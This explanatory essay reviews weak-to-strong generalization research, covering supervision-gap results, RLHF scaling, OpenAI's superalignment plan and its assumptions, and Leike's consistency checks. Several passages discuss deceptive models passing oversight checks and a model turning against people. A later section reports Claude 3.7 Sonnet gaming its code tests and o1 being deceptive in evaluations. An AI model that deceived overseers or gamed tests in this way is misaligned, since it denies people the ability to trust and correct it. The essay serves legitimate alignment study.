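*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) offers indirect evidence from reinforcement learning with partly incorrect rewards. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of rewards corrupted, but performance degraded at 50% for Llama models and for Qwen models on graph problems. The researchers link this difference to how quickly a model reaches its best training score. Models that reached it sooner tolerated less noise, which the researchers interpret as a sign of memorization. Familiarity could also explain the difference if Qwen's pretraining covered mathematics and science more thoroughly.

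Chess seems to contradict the idea that familiarity with a task helps, because the students had seen many games in pretraining. But those games didn't always contain the best moves, so familiarity might help only if the model has seen correct answers. That would explain the chess results, but not OpenAI's image experiment, in which students that had never seen a category label still beat their supervisor.

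### An open question

Burns and colleagues listed the contrast between language tasks and reward models as a question for future research, and nothing published since has settled it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* offers a partial explanation of why gains vary, but all 15 of its tasks come from OpenAI's language collection. Awano and Suzuki's theory does cover reward modeling, treating the reward as a sum of components, one for each task, with a supervisor that specializes in one component. This helps explain how a student could learn that component from weak labels, but not why reward models do worse than classifiers.

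The poor result isn't universal either. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, students trained with plain fine-tuning beat their supervisors in 9 of the 12 combinations, though often by small margins.

Wen and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, using the same two models and the same yes-or-no format for chat preferences, mathematics and code. Most of their hand-tuned methods scored low, and preferences didn't seem unusually difficult. This suggests that the choice of models, the format and the difficulty of the tests may account for some of the difference OpenAI found between tasks. But none of the three tests came from OpenAI's 22 language datasets, so we can't tell from this study whether scores on those datasets would have been higher under the same conditions. A direct test would train one pair of models in the same way on those datasets and on public preference data.

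## What the results imply for humans supervising superhuman AI

With plain fine-tuning, students usually fell well short of the strong ceiling on all three kinds of task. From this, Burns and colleagues inferred that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They weren't consistent about how likely this was. In the announcement they wrote only that RLHF "could" scale poorly, and in the paper's abstract that it "may". But in discussing the main results, they wrote that human-level supervision, used naively, "will be insufficient" to align superhuman models.

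### From a shortfall to a prediction about RLHF

This prediction follows from the experiments only if a small model can stand in for people, a trained classifier or reward model can stand in for a finished assistant, and a low PGR is a sign that alignment would fail.

Small models stood in for human supervisors in these experiments. The researchers named two mismatches between this setup and human supervision, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage, and both suggest that people would get worse results than the small models did. But people also have advantages over a small model, since they can look things up, run the code, spend a day on one answer, or admit that they don't know. Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether small models are a good substitute for people by having third-graders supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results look similar.

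The researchers didn't run any reinforcement learning either. Even on the preference task, they measured only the reward model's accuracy, which can be a poor guide to the quality of the assistant trained with it. Suppose a reward model judges answers perfectly except for one kind of bad answer, which it scores above everything else, and 1% of the assistant's answers are of this kind. On random pairs of answers, the reward model would be right about 98% of the time. But if a developer had the assistant write 100 answers and kept the one with the highest score, that answer would be bad 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reinforcement learning can optimize for high scores much more strongly than this. Including it would therefore probably make RLHF look worse, but the experiments don't measure how much worse.

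Inferring a failure of alignment from a low PGR is the hardest step to defend. A reward model with a PGR of 10% would still judge answers slightly better than the people who labeled its training data. An assistant trained with it might leave most of its knowledge of good answers unused, which is a loss of capability and a different problem from deceiving users. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) put the question in terms of capability, asking whether feedback from weaker humans can align a stronger model without making it less capable. They prove that a stronger model can learn from weaker feedback when training draws out knowledge it already has. A low PGR does become a safety problem when the lost accuracy concerns safety, for example when a reward model can't detect dangerous code that the underlying model could have detected.

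Still, there is a good case for the inference. The preference data is what OpenAI used for RLHF on its own product, and PGR on that data stayed near 10% as students grew. If PGR stays level while models improve, students fall further below their ceilings. In the earlier example of a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 75%, a PGR of 10% leaves the student 13.5 points below the ceiling. If a larger model raises the ceiling to 90%, the student scores 63%, and the shortfall doubles to 27 points. People's judgment won't improve as fast as the models, so developers should expect roughly this pattern if the 10% figure carries over. Overfitting to the supervisor was also worst when the gap between supervisor and student was largest. Finally, the claim covers only plain RLHF without additional work.

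The results support the claim that RLHF "may" scale poorly much better than the claim that it "will likely" do so. The 10% figure comes from a single proprietary mixture of data, and later tests on public preference data gave very uneven results. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their intended behavior, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. That is better than a simple reading of "scale poorly" would suggest, but it doesn't settle the matter, because developers no longer rely on plain RLHF alone and people can still judge much of what these models do.

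### The plan the method was meant to serve

Burns and colleagues didn't expect people to label everything a superhuman model might do. They saw weak-to-strong training as one part of a plan that the team's leaders, Leike and Sutskever, had set out earlier in 2023:

1. Developers build a model capable enough to automate machine learning research, including alignment research.
2. They align this model with the most scalable methods available, which might include RLHF, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training.
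3. They check the result by trying to provoke bad behavior and by studying the model's internal workings.
4. They give the model a large amount of computing power to find out how to align much smarter systems.

Weak-to-strong training belongs to step 2. The first model that can automate alignment research will probably already be superhuman in some important ways, so its developers couldn't rely on judging all its work themselves. They would start from a superhuman base model and use human labels to train it to answer questions such as these:

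- Does this behavior put people's lives or well-being at serious risk?
- Is this statement true?
- Does this behavior faithfully follow the user's instruction?
- Does this code contain a serious vulnerability or a backdoor, and is it safe to run?

Ideally, developers would train for several related questions and check that the answers are consistent. If the resulting judge were reliable enough, they could use it as a reward model to train an aligned research model. If it were too fragile for that, they could still question it by hand and use the answers to look for a more robust method.

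### Six assumptions

Burns and colleagues listed six further assumptions behind this plan. They didn't claim that these necessarily hold, and they wanted researchers to test them, work toward making them true, or prepare for them to be false. The experiments are relevant to only some of the assumptions.

The plan assumes that pretrained base models, however intelligent, won't have long-term goals or deceive their developers. All the student language models in the main experiments began as base models, but the researchers didn't test for deception. High scores wouldn't rule out deception, because a deceptive model could answer correctly wherever it expected someone to check.

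It also assumes that the judgments drawn from the base model hold up under optimization, or that alignment will need only a little optimization. OpenAI's experiments didn't test this because they had no reinforcement learning step. Wen and colleagues later trained an assistant on Claude Sonnet 4's own labels, and its good results are mildly encouraging, but that experiment had no weak supervisor.

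The language results are more relevant to a third assumption, that a superhuman model will have a concept such as honesty in a form that training can bring out. Students often learned the intended task from poor labels, as one would expect if they already represented it prominently. However, the model also has to extend the concept to new cases in a way that people would endorse if they understood as much as the model. People could supply the answers in all the test datasets, so the results can't show how a model would apply "honest" or "safe" to cases that people can't understand.

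Burns and colleagues also assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. They mention a gap of perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. The experiments covered gaps of that size and larger, so they provide real evidence about this case. But performance across a large gap depended heavily on the task, and classification scores can't show whether a moderately superhuman model would be good enough at research to solve alignment.

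Such experiments cannot test the other two assumptions. One is that AI will improve gradually enough for somewhat superhuman models to finish the work before superintelligence arrives. The other is that developers can align a research model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values and how to combine different people's values. OpenAI's experiments avoided those questions by treating each dataset's labels as correct. The research model might have to answer them later when it works on superintelligence, and it is unclear how people would know whether its answers were right.

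### Should an AI follow preferences as stated?

A commenter under the paper's post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, questioned whether the experiment was a sensible analogy. The commenter argued that it would be good news if a superintelligent model trained on our preferences simply adopted them, and more worrying if it treated them as a flawed version of some "correct" preferences and followed those instead. But in the experiment, a student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of zero and counts as a failure.

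The commenter recognized that going beyond the labels makes sense when people can't understand what the AI is doing. They may know they want it to do a good job without hurting anyone, but have no idea which of two incomprehensible actions would achieve this. But they would then know that they were choosing more or less at random, and the commenter doubted that anyone would train an AI on such labels. A better approach would be to fine-tune the model to follow instructions on ordinary tasks, where people know what good behavior looks like, and then tell it directly what they want.

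The plan above is in the paper's Appendix G, which a reply in the discussion pointed to. Under this plan, the model mostly judges matters of fact, such as whether code contains a backdoor. People who overlook a backdoor have made a mistake that they would want the model to correct. They also don't need to label cases where they can only guess. Jan Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, describes training a model on questions that people can answer, though less accurately than the model could, so that it learns to tell the truth on questions they can't answer.

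This reply works well for code security and honesty but less well for preferences, where it is harder to say what would make a considered choice mistaken. But OpenAI's preference task doesn't quite fit the objection either. The small model's labels were predictions of what people would choose, not statements of its own preferences, so a student that copied its errors would have been wrong about what people preferred. The experiment also didn't separate having the right values from understanding the task, which the commenter had been unsure about.

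The commenter's alternative also depends on generalization. A model that follows instructions on human-level tasks must keep following them on superhuman tasks, where people may be unable to tell whether it does. Burns and colleagues hoped to train models to judge whether a behavior follows an instruction, among other judgments, and this could provide a check. The commenter thought a model would probably keep following instructions unless it was deceptive, in which case none of these methods would work.

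### Leike's reservations

One of Leike's concerns in this December 2023 essay was that developers who use weak-to-strong training on tasks they can't evaluate are taking a "leap of faith on generalization". They might have plenty of evidence from other tasks and be able to run a few extremely expensive checks, but they would have to trust the method for most answers. Leike expected superhuman models to recognize when they were in this situation, which would make it a natural point for a model to turn against people. He said he was not a fan of taking the leap.

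He therefore suggested other uses for the method, many of them combined with scalable oversight, which improves the supervisor's judgment. For example, two AI systems could debate a question in front of human judges, and a strong model could then learn from the judges' verdicts. Or developers could train an assistant with scalable oversight alone and use a weak-to-strong reward model only to evaluate it. If the two disagreed, developers would have a reason to investigate, even if nobody knew which was right.

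Leike saw this as one consistency check among many. Others include asking the same question in different ways, comparing a model's claims with what researchers know about its inner workings, and checking that its stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. A model that passed them all would be either honest or a very consistent liar, and with enough checks, lying consistently might take more ability than the model has. This is reasonable as long as the same kind of deception is unlikely to pass many of the checks, but a model that had learned to say what people would believe could pass several without being honest.

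Many of Leike's proposed combinations use a weak-to-strong reward model to train another AI, so they depend on how accurate the reward model remains when that AI is heavily optimized for high scores. He acknowledged that the team hadn't studied this.

He also gave a rough estimate of how far the methods would have to reach. The target was models less than about four orders of magnitude of effective pretraining compute beyond human level, while he put superintelligence at more than ten. He thought existing ideas might plausibly cover the four:

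| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Plain weak-to-strong training | 1 |
| People judging work more easily than they can produce it | At least 1–2 |
| Scalable oversight or other techniques | The remaining 1–2 |

The middle row has some basis in OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In that work, the gap between how well its workers could write answers and how well they could judge them corresponded to about two or three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Leike called the four an educated guess with sizable error bars.

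The smallest and largest models in the weak-to-strong experiments were seven orders of magnitude apart in computing power, but the method did not succeed across that whole range on every task, so the experiments may not leave a comfortable margin over a gap of four. It is also unclear where people belong on a scale of computing power, because their strengths differ so much from those of models. Leike gave the example that GPT-4 would beat anyone at trivia but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperformed alignment researchers at every relevant task would probably be far ahead of them at many, so the real gap could well exceed four orders of magnitude.

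### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In OpenAI's main experiments, the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data were random samples from the same distribution. For example, a supervisor trained on SciQ questions labeled other SciQ questions. Supervising superhuman AI would break this condition, because people learn to judge code by working on human-written code and would then have to label, or trust a model to judge, code unlike any they had seen.

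Jeon and colleagues tested what happens when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. They compare such a supervisor to a radiologist who is used to one scanner and misreads images from another. In one test, supervisors learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labeled photographs from ImageNet-C, a version with 19 kinds of corruption. The students trained on these labels and were also tested on corrupted photographs. On 11 of the 19 kinds, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

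The pretrained student beat its supervisor on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data, though it was the stronger model in both cases. Greater capability alone therefore doesn't guarantee a gain. One possible explanation is that a supervisor makes more consistent mistakes on unfamiliar data, such as mistaking a blurred texture for the same object every time, and a student can easily learn those mistakes.

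Supervisors also became less alike in quality. When Jeon and colleagues trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their random starting points, accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Their method of weighting several supervisors, called RAVEN, takes advantage of this. The student's target is a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions:

target = θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ + … + θₘqₘ

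Here each q is one supervisor's prediction, and the weights θ add up to 1. Training alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the weights. Early on, this could give the most weight to whichever supervisor happened to match the untrained student's predictions. Training therefore starts with equal weights and only the examples on which all supervisors agree.

By the end of training, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it never saw correct labels. On unfamiliar data, the method beat the best alternative by 55% on images and 57% on text, in relative terms.

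Developers could apply the same idea to human annotators, some of whom adapt to new material better than others. It would help less if all the annotators made the same mistakes, because no choice of weights can recover a correct answer that none of them gave, and the early examples on which they all agree would include those mistakes.

The experiment covers a supervisor that labels different material from what it was trained on. If a developer collected labels only on easy cases, the student would also have to handle harder cases than it was trained on. OpenAI's chess results are discouraging on this second problem, since training on correctly labeled easy puzzles didn't improve performance on the hardest ones.

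### When capability comes from reinforcement learning

Burns and colleagues designed the setup around pretrained language models and said they would revise it if that approach stopped being dominant. Pretraining hasn't clearly lost its dominance, but reinforcement learning is now important too. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike wrote that pretraining had kept improving since 2022 while reinforcement learning had become "a much bigger deal".

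The plan assumes that developers can start with a safe base model, one that is already superhuman but has no long-term goals, and use its knowledge to build an aligned agent. If the superhuman abilities appear only during reinforcement learning, there may be no such model. Developers would then have to get honest judgments from a system that had already spent much of its training learning to obtain rewards.

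Leike noted that it hadn't been obvious that developers could align models through this change, because some theories of how alignment fails involve agents that learn harmful goals and become deceptive. Early models with heavy reinforcement learning did show worrying signs. He mentioned that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the tests for its code and that OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations. Still, he thought alignment increasingly looked solvable.

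Research on weak supervision has moved partway in the same direction. Anthropic's 2026 study of automated researchers kept a pretrained base model as the student, but other studies have changed the task or the training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved from classification to interactive tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. This is much closer to the work of today's AI agents than giving yes-or-no labels. The weak model supplied sequences of actions, including failed attempts, and the researchers arranged them in trees so that the strong model could learn which choices led to success or failure. They report substantial improvements in reasoning and decision-making.

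*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* studies reinforcement learning itself. The researchers tested partly incorrect rewards, very small training sets, and rewards that the model generated without outside answers. No smaller model acted as the supervisor, so the study doesn't directly revise OpenAI's setup, but it addresses a similar question about what a model learns from poor guidance.

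Models did better under weak supervision if, before reinforcement learning, their written reasoning logically supported their final answers. The variety of their answers was not a useful predictor. A three-billion-parameter Llama model initially failed under all three kinds of weak supervision. It succeeded under all three after further pretraining on relevant text and fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning, and the worked examples were essential. For a superhuman task, people might be unable to write such examples or check ones written by another model.
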